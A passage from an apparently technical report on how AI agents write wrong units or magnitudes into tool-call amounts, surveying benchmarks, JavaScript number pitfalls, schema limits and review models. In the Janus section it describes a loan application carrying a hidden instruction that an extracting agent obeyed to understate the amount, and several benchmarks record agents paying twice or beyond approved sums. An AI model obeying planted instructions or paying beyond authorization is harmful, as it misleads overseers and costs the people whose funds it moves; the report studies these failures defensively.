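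GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, added short numbers well but got worse as they grew:

| Digits in the longer number | Whole numbers | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 5–8 | 80% | 60% |
| 9–14 | about 40% | 15% |
| 15–20 | 15% | under 5% |

Average accuracy on fractions and scientific notation was below 20% even for the shortest numbers. This is worrying for scientific notation because an exponent that is off by 1 changes the number tenfold, but Yang, Hu and colleagues don't report how often the exponent was wrong.

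They did measure whether answers had the right length. When GPT-4o added whole numbers, the length was usually about right and the errors were in the digits. When the models had to pick the larger of two very long decimals, the length of their answers was off by 30 to 60 digits, probably because they left digits out. Leaving out digits before the decimal point would cause a huge error and leaving them out after it a negligible one, but the measure doesn't distinguish the two.

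The models also compared two whole numbers more accurately when the numbers had the same length. People find numbers of different lengths easier to compare, because the longer one is obviously larger. An agent with this weakness might not notice that a balance has three extra digits, though many of the test numbers were far longer than any balance.

To improve the results, Yang, Hu and colleagues then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch with text tokens of one, two or three digits. Single digits worked best, especially on numbers longer than those in the training data. The gap narrowed in larger models but didn't reverse.

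Fine-tuning an existing model also helped. After brief training on all the tasks, Llama 3.1 8B matched or beat GPT-4o at comparing numbers, adding decimals and dividing, but it hardly improved at tasks about individual digits. Changing the tokenizer during fine-tuning made the model worse because it disrupted what the model had already learned. Zheng and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their new split used text tokens that Llama had already been trained on.

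Finally, they trained the model to write out every step of a calculation. It then added five- and six-digit decimals without a mistake, while GPT-4o got 78% of the five-digit sums and 66% of the six-digit sums right. But each answer took about 17 times as long, and for longer numbers the steps didn't fit in the 2,000 tokens they allowed.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models, which their developers have since replaced. Accuracy still fell with length, unless the model reasoned at length before answering:

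| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

The longer reasoning used 21 times as many text tokens per question. It also made Gemini slightly worse on the shorter numbers.

These figures may understate what the models can do. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.7% of a set of school problems but 85.5% of a harder version, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved only 26.4% of the easier set. Ni notes that leading models solve over 95% of the GSM8K problems that both sets are based on. The scoring probably rejected some correct answers, as the faulty checkers for French and Greek did, and it could have done the same with the long numbers.

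### Copying and counting digits

Agents copy long numbers more often than they add to them. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models by giving them lists of 28-digit decimals and asking for a program that contained every number exactly. With 100 numbers in the list, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, made no mistakes in about 200 attempts, or more than half a million digits. This suggests that it would rarely miscopy a single amount.

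When the list had 300 numbers, no model copied all of it. In 45% of those attempts, the program contained none of the numbers. Many of the failures seem to have been omissions, and Haque and colleagues suspect that some outputs hit a length limit. An agent passing on a long list of payments should therefore hand over the file rather than retype it, as they also recommend.

Random digits may be easier to copy than a row of zeros, because a model can lose its place among identical symbols. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many identical items, typically letters separated by commas, each of 205 models could count before it usually got the number wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Past its limit, a model often gave a round number or missed the right answer by exactly 100.

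Eighteen zeros is well below the median limit, but some models had limits of 10 or 12. The limit also depended heavily on how the items looked. One leading model counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Zeros in a number have no separators, which makes them more like the unbroken strings that Zhang and colleagues used. When GPT-4o mini was asked to count the a's in 10 to 20 letters step by step, it was right 46% of the time with an unbroken string and 97% with clearly separated letters. Its errors on the unbroken strings were all undercounts. If a model did this with zeros, each missed zero would make the amount ten times smaller.

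Dai and Fan also had two models copy the items into a tool call, which few other tests do. Both copied a few hundred items exactly before making mistakes. Reasoning before answering did not change the median count, so it may not reliably prevent miscounted zeros either.

Two papers give examples of such mistakes with actual digits. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested showing an agent its text as an image, as a defence against malicious instructions. When Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6 transcribed the pages, many of the discrepancies were in long runs of digits, including miscounted zeros. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, GPT-Realtime-1.5 left off the last digit when it read the ten-digit identifier 3342331444 aloud. Reading an image or speaking adds a difficulty that an ordinary tool call doesn't have. The second number was an identifier, so its size didn't matter,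 but dropping the last digit of an amount would divide it by about ten (r = 0.1).

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests of arithmetic, counting and copying, so applying it to tool calls is an inference. Most payments have fewer than nine digits, and current models should handle those well. An agent that calculates in code avoids most of the arithmetic errors, but it still has to copy the numbers into the code correctly, and the result also depends on how the software stores and writes numbers.

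### Whole numbers above 2⁵³

JSON sets no limit on the length of a number, but many programs that read JSON do. JavaScript stores ordinary numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent every whole number exactly up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Above that, it can store only every second whole number, then every fourth, and so on. The JSON standard, RFC 8259, warns that programs may disagree on whole numbers of 2⁵³ or larger.

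Suppose an agent looks up order 1234567890123456789 and copies the number correctly. JavaScript's `JSON.parse` converts it to a slightly different number, which JavaScript displays as 1234567890123456800. About 256 consecutive order numbers become the same number, so a refund could fail or go to the wrong customer. Python's JSON reader keeps whole numbers exact, so the error may not show up in a test written in Python. Sending the order number as a string avoids the error.

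The same rounding hardly matters for an amount, because it changes the value by at most one part in nine quadrillion, which leaves r almost exactly 1. Payments in cents don't reach 2⁵³ until about $90 trillion, but cryptocurrency amounts with 18 decimals pass it at less than a hundredth of a coin.

Decimals of any size can be slightly off, because floating-point format can't store most of them exactly. In both JavaScript and Python, 4.35 × 100 gives 434.99999999999994. If a tool converts $4.35 to cents this way and drops the decimals, it pays $4.34. Rounding to the nearest cent gives the right amount.

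### When an exponent disappears

Exponents can cause far larger errors. Under the ECMAScript specification, JavaScript uses an exponent when it converts numbers of 10²¹ or more, or smaller than 0.000001, to text. This is harmless if the next program can read exponents, but JavaScript's `parseInt` can't. It converts its input to text and, unlike `parseFloat`, stops reading at a decimal point or an exponent.

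| Number | As text in JavaScript | Result of `parseInt` |
|---|---|---|
| 999 × 10¹⁸ | "999000000000000000000" | 999 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²¹ | "1e+21" | 1 |
| 0.000005 | "0.000005" | 0 |
| 0.0000005 | "5e-7" | 5 |

In the second row, r is 10⁻²¹. In the last row it is 10⁷, because 5 is ten million times 0.0000005. A developer who uses `parseInt` to round down to whole units would expect 0 there but gets 5, so the tool buys five units when it should buy none. MDN warns against using `parseInt` this way for very large or very small numbers. `Math.trunc` drops the decimals without turning the number into text and gives the right result in every row.

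A model can also write the exponent itself. In a numeric argument, `5e3` means 5,000. If the tool takes the amount as text and passes "5e3" to JavaScript's `parseInt`, it gets 5, a thousandth of the intended amount. Python's `int` raises an error on "5e3", and so does JavaScript's `BigInt`, which handles whole numbers of any length.

Ordinary tests can easily miss the fault because JavaScript switches to exponents only at certain sizes. A tool that runs `parseInt` on amounts with 18 decimals would correctly send 1, 10 or 999 coins, but if asked for 1,000, it would send a single unit of the smallest denomination.

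## How often tests find errors of magnitude

Several recent benchmarks test how agents handle money and data, but none of those described below counts how often an agent writes the wrong unit or scale in a tool call. Earlier tests don't count this either. In INTENT2TX, 1% to 8% of transactions ran but had the wrong effect, a figure that combines all causes, and Reddy and colleagues' format study couldn't distinguish misread separators from bad arithmetic. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks that let agents make payments and from tests of written answers. The payment benchmarks record wrong payments but not wrong units, while some of the written tests do count unit errors.

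### Agents that spend money

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a wallet and 80 tasks that involved buying data, such as share prices and company filings, from simulated sellers. Some sellers tried to cheat, for instance by asking for a second payment for the same file. Each model attempted each task once, which makes 960 runs, and 175 of them failed:

| Main reason for failure | Runs | Share of all 960 runs |
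|---|---|---|
| Paid twice for the same data | 55 | 5.7% |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 | 5.7% |
| Wrong final answer | 25 | 2.6% |
| Unsupported evidence or delivery | 12 | 1.3% |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 | 1.0% |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 | 1.0% |
| Did not finish | 8 | 0.8% |

Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 78. None of the five made payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, passed 36. BlockRun employs the authors and operates the gateway through which all the models ran, so it has a commercial interest in agents that buy things.

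The two most common failures, accepting an inflated quote and paying twice, are errors of judgment. In both cases, each payment is for the amount the agent intended, so the error factor is 1.

The benchmark can reveal unit errors in payments only if the agent writes the amounts itself. Chen and colleagues give prices in decimal dollars, such as $0.001, but don't describe the arguments of the payment tool. USDC has six decimals, so $0.001 is 1,000 on the ledger, and either the agent or the surrounding software has to convert it. If the software does this and the agent only accepts or declines a quote, the agent can't get the unit wrong. A hundredfold overpayment would also have been easy to notice, because on a $0.001 item it would cost $0.10, four times the budget of one published task, but no run failed mainly because it went over budget.

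Unit errors could more easily have affected the final answers. In the same published task, the agent has to multiply share prices by share counts given in thousands and report the total in millions of dollars. If it forgets to divide the product by 1,000, the answer is a thousand times too large. This mistake would fall under "wrong final answer", but Chen and colleagues don't report how many of those 25 answers were off by such a factor.

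The payments in Rupawalla (2026), *Bank-World*, are much larger. Four models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol) each made eight attempts at each of 50 tasks set in two simulated banks, for a total of 1,600 attempts. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and charge a processing fee for each. In 27 of the 32 attempts at this task, the agent subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. In 23 of those, the customer received $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09, so r = 0.98.

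This resembles a case where an agent and its tool both convert a refund to cents, because each step is reasonable on its own. But the agents here used the right unit throughout and counted the fees twice, so this was an accounting error rather than a representation error.

The error in another task is easier to mistake for a unit error. The bank had authorized instalments of 35% of what it owed two suppliers, or $6,720 and $4,760, but in five of its eight attempts Opus 5.5 paid the full $19,200 and $13,600. Both payments were therefore too large by the same factor, 2.857 (1 / 0.35), as they would be if the agent had used the wrong currency. A constant error factor is only a clue, and somebody still has to find out where the wrong number came from.

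Rupawalla doesn't attribute any of these errors to units. In most of the attempts with double fees, the amounts were otherwise correct to the cent, which suggests that the agents read the format of the bank's tools correctly. But the tools may take amounts in dollars, the unit used in the bank's records, in which case the agents had nothing to convert. Rupawalla keeps the full records private to prevent models from training on them, so other researchers can't check the remaining failures for unit errors.

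Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, using nine models that have since been replaced by newer ones. They then had a language model search the logs of four benchmarks for behaviour that the scores had missed. In flight-booking tasks, it found agents that had paid with the wrong credit card. This mistake is serious, but it isn't a representation error, because the amount can still be right. Kapoor and colleagues have published the logs, which record every call to the models, so the same method could also find magnitude errors.

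### Unit errors in financial answers and data analysis

*FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculations, counts "Unit/Precision" errors as a category. Its error analysis covers 200 answers from each of six models. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek v3.2 made three such errors each, and Mathstral, a small mathematics model, made twelve. The six models made 35 in 1,200 answers, or 2.9%. They got 685 answers wrong, so about 5% of the wrong answers had an error of this kind. That is close to the 4% of errors that Karim and colleagues attributed to units or currencies in school mathematics problems.

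Even this count includes errors that have nothing to do with units. In the category's example, GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 and calculated a rebate of $355.25 instead of $356.27. Here r = 0.997, whereas a wrong unit can produce an error of a factor of 100 or 1,000. If most of the 35 errors were like this one, the rate of large magnitude errors was well below 2.9%.

*FinanceReasoning* (2025) uses an even broader category, calculation errors, which covers unit conversions, percentages, rounding and plus or minus signs. It examines 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote short programs to do its calculations, and places 32 of them (40%) in this category. Since a program rarely gets the arithmetic itself wrong, conversions and formats may account for many of the 32. But the sample includes only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often DeepSeek-R1 made such mistakes overall.

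Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, *Fin-RATE*. They asked 17 models 7,500 questions about company reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and three of those models also judged the answers. One of their 13 error types, "Units and Scales", covers misused financial units, references to the wrong currency, and confusion between ratios and absolute values. The main results show how common this type was only in a chart, without giving a number.

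A figure would be hard to interpret anyway. The judges could assign several error types to one wrong answer, and Jiang and colleagues kept every type that at least one judge chose, which tends to inflate the counts. The category also doesn't separate errors by size, so an answer in millions instead of billions counts the same as one in Canadian instead of US dollars. Jiang and colleagues' discussion mostly attributes wrong answers to invented claims, misunderstood questions and confusion between companies or years.

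Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) test units more directly in *TrustDABench*. They gave eight models questions about spreadsheets and other data files, which the models could analyse with code. They then changed the files in ways that left the correct answers the same. In the unit test, they converted a whole column to another unit and updated its label, for example changing 42 kg to 42,000 g, but left the question unchanged. They used only questions that a model would get wrong if it overlooked the new unit.

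The failure rate for each type of change is

failures after the change / questions the model had answered correctly before it

This leaves out questions that were already too hard for the model. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the unit, because a model may also fail a question on the second attempt by chance. A comparison with harmless changes, such as reordering the rows, would give some idea of how often that happens.

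Only 15 of the benchmark's 2,340 altered questions test units, so one extra failure changes a model's rate by at least about seven percentage points. Shi and colleagues plot the rate for this test but don't state it. Averaged over all 12 types of harmless change and both of their datasets, the rate ranged from 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. Most models did worst when the files contained extra rows that weren't observations, such as totals, or when the data had been split across sheets.

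They also group the changes by difficulty. The unit test is in the same group as questions in which they rewrote values, for instance by turning numbers into text with thousands separators. This group caused slightly more failures than the group in which they rearranged whole tables. Changing how a number is written can therefore cause as much trouble as moving it, even when the file states the new unit. But 84 of the group's 99 questions concern rewritten values, so the result is weak evidence about units in particular.

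### What a pass rate leaves out

Most of these benchmarks score an answer or a task as right or wrong, which is reasonable for comparing models but doesn't measure how much damage an error would do. In one task from Chen and colleagues, a seller asked for a second payment of $0.001 for a file the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid it, spent $0.013 in total and failed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the file from another seller for $0.010, spent $0.022 in total and passed. Sonnet's run would have received the same failing score if the second payment had been a thousand times larger.

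Their estimate of wasted money doesn't solve this, because it counts the full cost of every failed run, including the cost of running the model. Sonnet's payment tasks cost 44 cents each on average, so an unnecessary payment of a tenth of a cent could add over 400 times that amount to the estimate.

In one of the banking tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol repaid a loan with $33,953.34, which was the correct sum. But the bank had approved $33,973.81, and the agent should have asked for a new approval. The attempt scored zero. Opus 5.5 also failed when it overpaid the two suppliers by a total of $21,320. Pass rates alone don't show the difference between these two failures.

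The grader in the *FinRetrieval* benchmark has to describe the gap between a wrong figure and the right one, but the score for each of the 7,000 answers is only right or wrong. The answers and the correct values are public, so anyone could calculate how many times too large or too small each wrong figure is.

*FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice errors in financial statements, sorts the errors by size into bands of under 1%, 1–5%, 5–20% and over 20%. These bands work well for bookkeeping errors but are too coarse for unit errors, because a figure that is 25% too high falls in the same band as one that is a hundred times too high.

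### Counting errors by size

A better measure would be the distribution of log₁₀ r, the number of places by which the decimal point has moved. Some of the errors above look very different on this scale:

| Error | r | log₁₀ r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol's loan payment, compared with the approved sum | 0.9994 | −0.0003 |
| Return fees charged twice | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Figure raised by 25%, as in *FinVerBench* | 1.25 | 0.10 |
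| Opus 5.5's payments to suppliers | 2.86 | 0.46 |
| Cents entered in a tool that counts dollars | 100 | 2 |

A benchmark could report how many calls fall into each band of this scale, counting amounts that are too large separately from those that are too small. A cluster at 2 or −2 would suggest that agents are likely confusing cents with whole currency units, and one at 3 or −3 would suggest likely errors with milliseconds or thousands separators. Calls that the tool rejects need a separate count because they have no executed quantity. Refunds that the agent enters as charges also need one, because a negative number has no logarithm.

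The test also has to rule out errors of judgment. If the agent must work out what it owes a supplier, a wrong payment can come from a bad decision or a wrong unit. An instruction to refund $42 requires little judgment, so any other amount is almost certainly an error in reading or writing the number.

In this example, which uses invented error rates, an agent makes 10,000 refunds of $42, worth $420,000 in total, and gets ten of them wrong. Nothing caps the refunds at the original payment.

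| What the ten customers receive | Correct refunds | log₁₀ r of the ten errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42.01 | 99.9% | 0.0001 | $0.10 too much |
| $0.42 | 99.9% | −2 | $415.80 too little |
| $4,200 | 99.9% | 2 | $41,580 too much |

All three agents have the same pass rate. But the ten hundredfold overpayments cost almost 10% of the value of all the refunds, while the ten hundredfold underpayments fall short by only 0.1%. In general, if N is the number of refunds, p the share that go wrong and A the correct amount,

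total error = N × p × A × (r − 1)

For large overpayments, r − 1 grows almost in proportion to r. For underpayments, it can't fall below −1, because the smallest possible payment is zero. The logarithm of r has the same size whether an agent overpays or underpays by a given factor, so a benchmark should also report the total error in money.

Averaging the logarithms would also hide the problem. With ten hundredfold overpayments, the average of log₁₀ r over all 10,000 refunds is 10 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.002. The average would be the same if every refund were 19 cents too high, but that would cost about $1,940, while the ten overpayments cost $41,580. The few very large errors matter most, and only the full distribution shows them.

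Errors of magnitude are also hard to catch in a small test. If one refund in a thousand goes wrong, the chance that a test with n refunds finds no error is 0.999ⁿ, which is 92% for 80 refunds, 38% for 960 and about 5% for 3,000. The five models with no payment errors in 80 tasks had many chances to fall for a dishonest seller, and GPT-6 Astra resisted all 127 traps it encountered. But their record wouldn't rule out a hundredfold error in one payment in a thousand, even if those models had written every amount themselves.

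A test can be much smaller if it concentrates on the difficult cases. Suppose 2% of a shop's refunds are in yen, and the agent multiplies 5% of those by 100 when it shouldn't. One refund in a thousand is then a hundred times too large. A random sample would need about 3,000 refunds to have a 95% chance of including such an error, but 60 refunds in yen would be enough. The tester can multiply the error rate for yen by yen's share of the shop's refunds to estimate how often the mistake would happen in practice.

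## Checks in the tool that catch a wrong magnitude

The number 4200 in a call to a refund tool could mean $42 or $4,200. To catch a mistake, the tool must compare the number with something else, such as a stated unit, a range of normal values, the original charge or the customer's request. Developers can add these comparisons at several points, from when the agent writes the argument to when it receives the tool's reply.

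### The unit in the argument's name

The easiest change is to rename the argument, so that `amount` becomes `amount_cents` and `timeout` becomes `timeout_ms`. According to tianpan.co, this should work better than a note in the description, because the agent may have read the description thousands of tokens earlier but has to write the name immediately before the number. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* also recommends clear names, and descriptions for the important arguments. Neither page gives measurements.

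Some evidence comes from an experiment on a different question. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) built a system that checks and records an agent's payments, and tested it on 50 invented loan applications. One agent extracted the amount from each application in euro cents, in a field named `amount_minor`. A second agent, which could also see the original text, recommended whether to lend. Both ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model.

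In one run, Arslan removed a sentence about the lending limit from the second agent's instructions. It turned out to be the only sentence there that gave the unit. The agent then declined 11 of the 20 ordinary applications because the amount did not seem to match the text, and in ten of those it had read cents as euros. When Arslan stated the unit but still left out the limit, the agent declined none because of a mismatch.

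The name `amount_minor` was therefore not enough for this model. `amount_cents` might have worked better, because "minor" helps only a reader who knows the term, but "cents" would be misleading for yen. The agent was reading a number here, so the result is weak evidence about how names affect the arguments an agent writes.

Some values can carry their own unit. In the ISO 8601 standard, `PT5M` means five minutes, so it can't be off by a factor of a thousand the way a bare 300 can when seconds are mistaken for milliseconds. But leaving out the T gives `P5M`, which means five months, about 44,000 times as long.

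### Amount and currency as one object

A tool that handles several currencies can require the currency and the amount together:

```json
{"money": {"currency": "USD", "minor_units": 4200}}
```

If both fields are required, the schema rejects an amount without a currency, and an agent that copies the object into another call copies the currency too. The tool can also check the currency against the order. This would catch the refund of a ¥4,200 order that went out as $42.00, an error too small to trigger most limits.

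The order of the fields may also matter. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's guide to making Claude follow a schema, explains that Claude writes required fields in the order the schema lists them. If the currency comes first, the model has already written "JPY" when it reaches the number. This seems likely to help for the same reason as putting the unit in the field name.

The object still doesn't show whether the agent converted the amount to cents. If the agent writes 42 instead of 4200, the object is a valid refund of 42 cents. A developer can make the unit visible by taking the amount as text and requiring exactly as many decimals as the currency has. To refund $42, the agent then has to write "42.00", and if it writes "4200", the tool can reject it because the decimal point is missing. This check doesn't help with yen, which has no decimal places, so "420000" and "4200" are both in the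 correct format.

### Rules in the schema and rules in prose

Developers could put many of these rules in the tool schema, where software can enforce them, but they seldom do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, examined 721,320 parameters (the equivalent of arguments) in the published descriptions of 2,501 public web services. Only 15.2% had any rule that software could check:

| Rule in the schema | Share of parameters |
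|---|---|
| List of allowed values | 7.5% |
| Pattern or format | 6.6% |
| Numeric minimum or maximum | 1.1% |

Another 0.5% had a numeric limit only in the description, where no program would enforce it. These made up about one in three of the limits.

Li and colleagues then sent slightly wrong values to live services from 27 companies. They excluded values that the service understood anyway. When the schema contained the rule, all 111 wrong values caused an error. When only the description contained it, 44 of 61 failed without an error. In one people-search service, the filter for companies with 51 to 200 employees had to be written "51,200". Given "51-200", the service ignored the filter without an error and returned 160,884 people instead of 28,417.

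The first result is partly true by construction, because a validator that enforces a schema will catch what the schema forbids. All the calls went through Monid, a service that resells access to other companies' tools, and Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the calls reached those companies. The second result is more informative, because it shows that the companies' own software often didn't catch mistakes that the schema allowed. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, which has an interest in showing that its validator is useful, but they have published the records of every call.

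Li and colleagues also had 12 models write the calls. One field took a department, and its description gave only the example "executive". The models failed on all 88 attempts because they never chose a name the service accepted. It accepted "hr", for example, but returned no results for "human_resources". After the researchers moved the list of allowed values into the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

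These tests covered search terms and formats, not payments. A list of allowed values can cover units, but not every correct refund amount. For example, a tool that takes `"unit": "ms"` or `"unit": "s"` next to a duration can list both units and convert the number itself. Currency codes probably need a list less because they are a public standard. In a similar case, the models correctly guessed standard language codes such as "en", although the description didn't mention any.

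### How narrow a numeric limit has to be

For the number itself, the schema can set a minimum and a maximum, and a short calculation shows when they work. Suppose legitimate values run from a to b, both above zero, and the tool rejects everything else. An error that multiplies the number by k turns the smallest legitimate value into ka, and the tool catches every such error only if ka is above b. An error that divides by k turns the largest value into b/k, and the tool catches all of those only if b/k is below a. Both conditions come to the same thing:

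b / a < k

The legitimate range has to be narrower, as a ratio, than the error.

| Value | Legitimate range | b / a | Mistake | k | Catches every error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp in seconds | 2001 to 2286 | 10 | milliseconds | 1,000 | yes |
| Command timeout | 1 second to 10 minutes | 600 | milliseconds | 1,000 | yes |
| Kafka retention | 10 minutes to 7 days | 1,008 | seconds | 1,000 | no, narrowly |
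| Discount as a fraction | 0.01 to 0.9 | 90 | per cent | 100 | yes |
| USDC payment | $0.01 to $1 million | 10⁸ | 18 decimals instead of 6 | 10¹² | yes |
| Refund | $1 to $5,000 | 5,000 | dollars and cents | 100 | no |
| Price in euros | €5 to €500 | 100 | lev | 1.96 | no |

Range checks work well for timestamps. The count starts in 1970, so these dates are already far from zero, and even a range of 285 years covers only a factor of 10. An appointment tool could accept only the next ten years. The largest accepted value would then be about 1.2 times the smallest, and the check would catch many other mistakes as well.

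In the Kafka row, a week's retention written in seconds but read as milliseconds becomes just over ten minutes, so a ten-minute minimum doesn't catch the error. A company that never keeps records for less than an hour can raise the minimum to an hour, which catches it and lowers the ratio to 168.

A limit of $1 to $5,000 allows a hundredfold overpayment whenever the correct refund is $50 or less, as with the $42 refund sent as $4,200. It also allows a hundredfold underpayment whenever the correct refund is $100 or more. Since most shops make many small refunds, the limit would miss many overpayments.

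A shop can narrow the range by treating large refunds separately. In an example from tianpan.co, 99% of refunds are under $200, and a person must approve anything far above that. If the threshold is $200 and the smallest refund is $5, the largest refund that passes without approval is only 40 times the smallest, so every hundredfold overpayment stops for approval. About one correct refund in a hundred also has to wait.

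#### The original charge as a ceiling

The tool can also set a different limit for each order, because no refund should exceed what the customer paid. For a full refund this works perfectly against overpayment, since any increase at all goes over the ceiling. For a partial refund of x on an order of C, an error by a factor of k still passes if

x ≤ C / k

If an agent sends 100 times the correct refund on a $500 order, a ceiling set at the order total doesn't block the payment when the correct refund is $5 or less. For example, an agent that owes the customer $4 for a late delivery could send $400. The ceiling also doesn't block refunds that are too small, such as a full refund of $42 sent as 42 cents.

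A separate tool for full refunds that takes only the order number avoids the problem, because the agent has no amount to write. A tool for returned items also avoids it if the agent names the items and the tool adds up their prices. An optional amount is less safe, because the agent may fill it in when it shouldn't. When Li and colleagues showed models a tool with twenty parameters, two of the models always filled in fields whose values they couldn't know, while five never did.

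#### Where to enforce the limit

Anthropic's strict mode for tool calls doesn't support numeric limits. A request that includes one causes an error, so Anthropic provides a helper that moves the limit into the argument's description. After that, only the tool's own code can enforce it. According to a comparison by dottxt, a provider of structured-output software, OpenAI and Google's Gemini enforce a minimum and maximum while the model is writing.

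Software that enforces a schema by blocking any token that would break it could hide a unit error. Suppose a tool takes dollars, with a maximum of 500, and the model starts to write a $42 refund in cents, as 4200. After 420, another zero would exceed the limit, so the software might block it and leave a valid refund of $420. A rule requiring decimals could similarly turn "4200" into "4200.00". A limit meant to catch unit errors should therefore be in the tool's code, which can reject the finished number and explain why. Such checks take little time. In Arslan's system, checking a payment against a schema, two policy rules and a risk limit took 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds, excluding the time to read and write the log.

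A limit in the tool checks only the amount the agent declares, so it can miss an amount the agent misread before the call. Arslan's system refused every loan declared above €5,000. One application asked for €40,000 but contained a hidden instruction to write the amount as 400000 cents, and the extracting agent obeyed and declared €4,000. When Arslan replaced the second agent with a program that approved everything, the system paid the €4,000 because it was under the limit. The extracting agent was tricked, but dropping a zero by mistake would have had the same result.

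### Unit types in the compiler

Once the number is inside the tool, the programming language can keep track of its unit. In a language with unit types, a value's type includes its unit, and the compiler rejects programs that mix units. F# has offered this for years.

*A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) defines a small formal language of this kind. It allows addition only between values in the same unit, so adding metres to feet is a type error even though both are lengths. The programmer has to write out the conversion, and the checker accepts it only between units of the same dimension, so it would reject a conversion from metres to seconds.

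The conversion factors can be wrong too. Allen mentions a weather model in which one equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, an error by a factor of 10¹². Allen's checker finds some of these by looking for contradictions. If a program declares that a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 metres, a yard must be

3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144 metres

If a program also declares that a yard is 0.9 metres, this contradicts what it has already declared, and the checker rejects the set. But the checker can only catch a wrong conversion factor if the declarations give at least two ways to convert between the same units. If a program declared only that a dollar is 10 cents, the checker would miss the error because no other declaration would contradict it.

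Unit types would probably have prevented the fault in the Alma app, which seems to have passed a timeout in seconds to a function that expects milliseconds. The number and the function were in the same program, so a compiler could have compared their units.

Unit types stop helping when the number comes from a model. The JSON of a tool call contains only 42, without a type, so the programmer has to decide in advance to treat the number as cents. If the agent meant dollars, the program pays $0.42, and the compiler reports no error because every later step consistently treats the number as cents. The mistaken timeouts that code-review-graph wrote for Claude Code went uncaught for a similar reason, because a settings file stores 5000 without a unit.

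One of Allen's theorems shows that a program can drop its unit labels after the checker has approved it and still compute the same results. The labels check what the programmer wrote, and the agent's number arrives only after that check is over. Unit types are still worthwhile in a payment tool because they protect all the conversions after the first, but they can't check the first one.

### A second model that reads the arguments

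Another language model can compare the number with a customer's message, which a fixed rule can't do. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which agents try out their tool calls before making them for real. Ordinary code first checks each call against the schema's rules, and then a helper model looks for values that pass those rules but don't make sense, such as "Apple Inc." where the description asks for a stock ticker like AAPL.

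In one test, GPT-4o wrote calls for a set of tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. People sorted the failed calls into syntactic errors, which break the schema, and semantic errors, which fit the schema but have an unsuitable value.

| Helper model | Correct calls accepted | Syntactic errors caught | Semantic errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
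| GPT-4.1 nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The size of the helper made little difference. According to tianpan.co, a model that reviews tool calls tends to approve unit errors because it learned the same habits as the model that made them. These results are some evidence against that, because GPT-4o wrote all the calls and still caught more of its own semantic errors than the other two models did. But Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the errors involved units. If the description doesn't give the unit, the reviewer also has to guess it and may well make the same guess.

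The reviewer's instructions matter at least as much. Zhang and colleagues told their reviewer to use common sense about ranges, for example that an interest rate should lie between 0 and 1, and to accept the call when in doubt. The range rule would catch a rate of 5 in a tool that takes fractions, but not a $4,200 refund to a customer who asked for $42, because $4,200 is an ordinary amount. The paper's main text lists the user's task among the reviewer's inputs, but its appendix lists only the call and the schema. The printed instructions don't include comparing the amount with the request, the check a payments reviewer would need most.

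Telling the helper to accept doubtful calls lowers the share of errors it catches, but it also makes the helper less likely to stop correct calls. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 refunds and gets ten of them wrong. A helper that catches 65% of the errors would stop six or seven. If it also stopped 1% of the correct refunds, about a hundred customers would have to wait, and most of the alarms would be false. Zhang and colleagues saw no false alarms, though they don't report how many correct calls they checked.

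Another arrangement gives the conversion to a second model. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026), each tool has its own model, which receives the request in ordinary language, converts the units, checks the ranges and runs the tool. The main agent only has to send "refund forty-two dollars", and the tool's model, which has a single schema to follow, writes 4200. This avoids the confusion of having many tools with different conventions in one agent's context, but it doesn't add an independent check, because the model that converts the amount also validates the result. A simple program could add one by converting the number back to dollars and comparing it with the request.

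### Restating the amount

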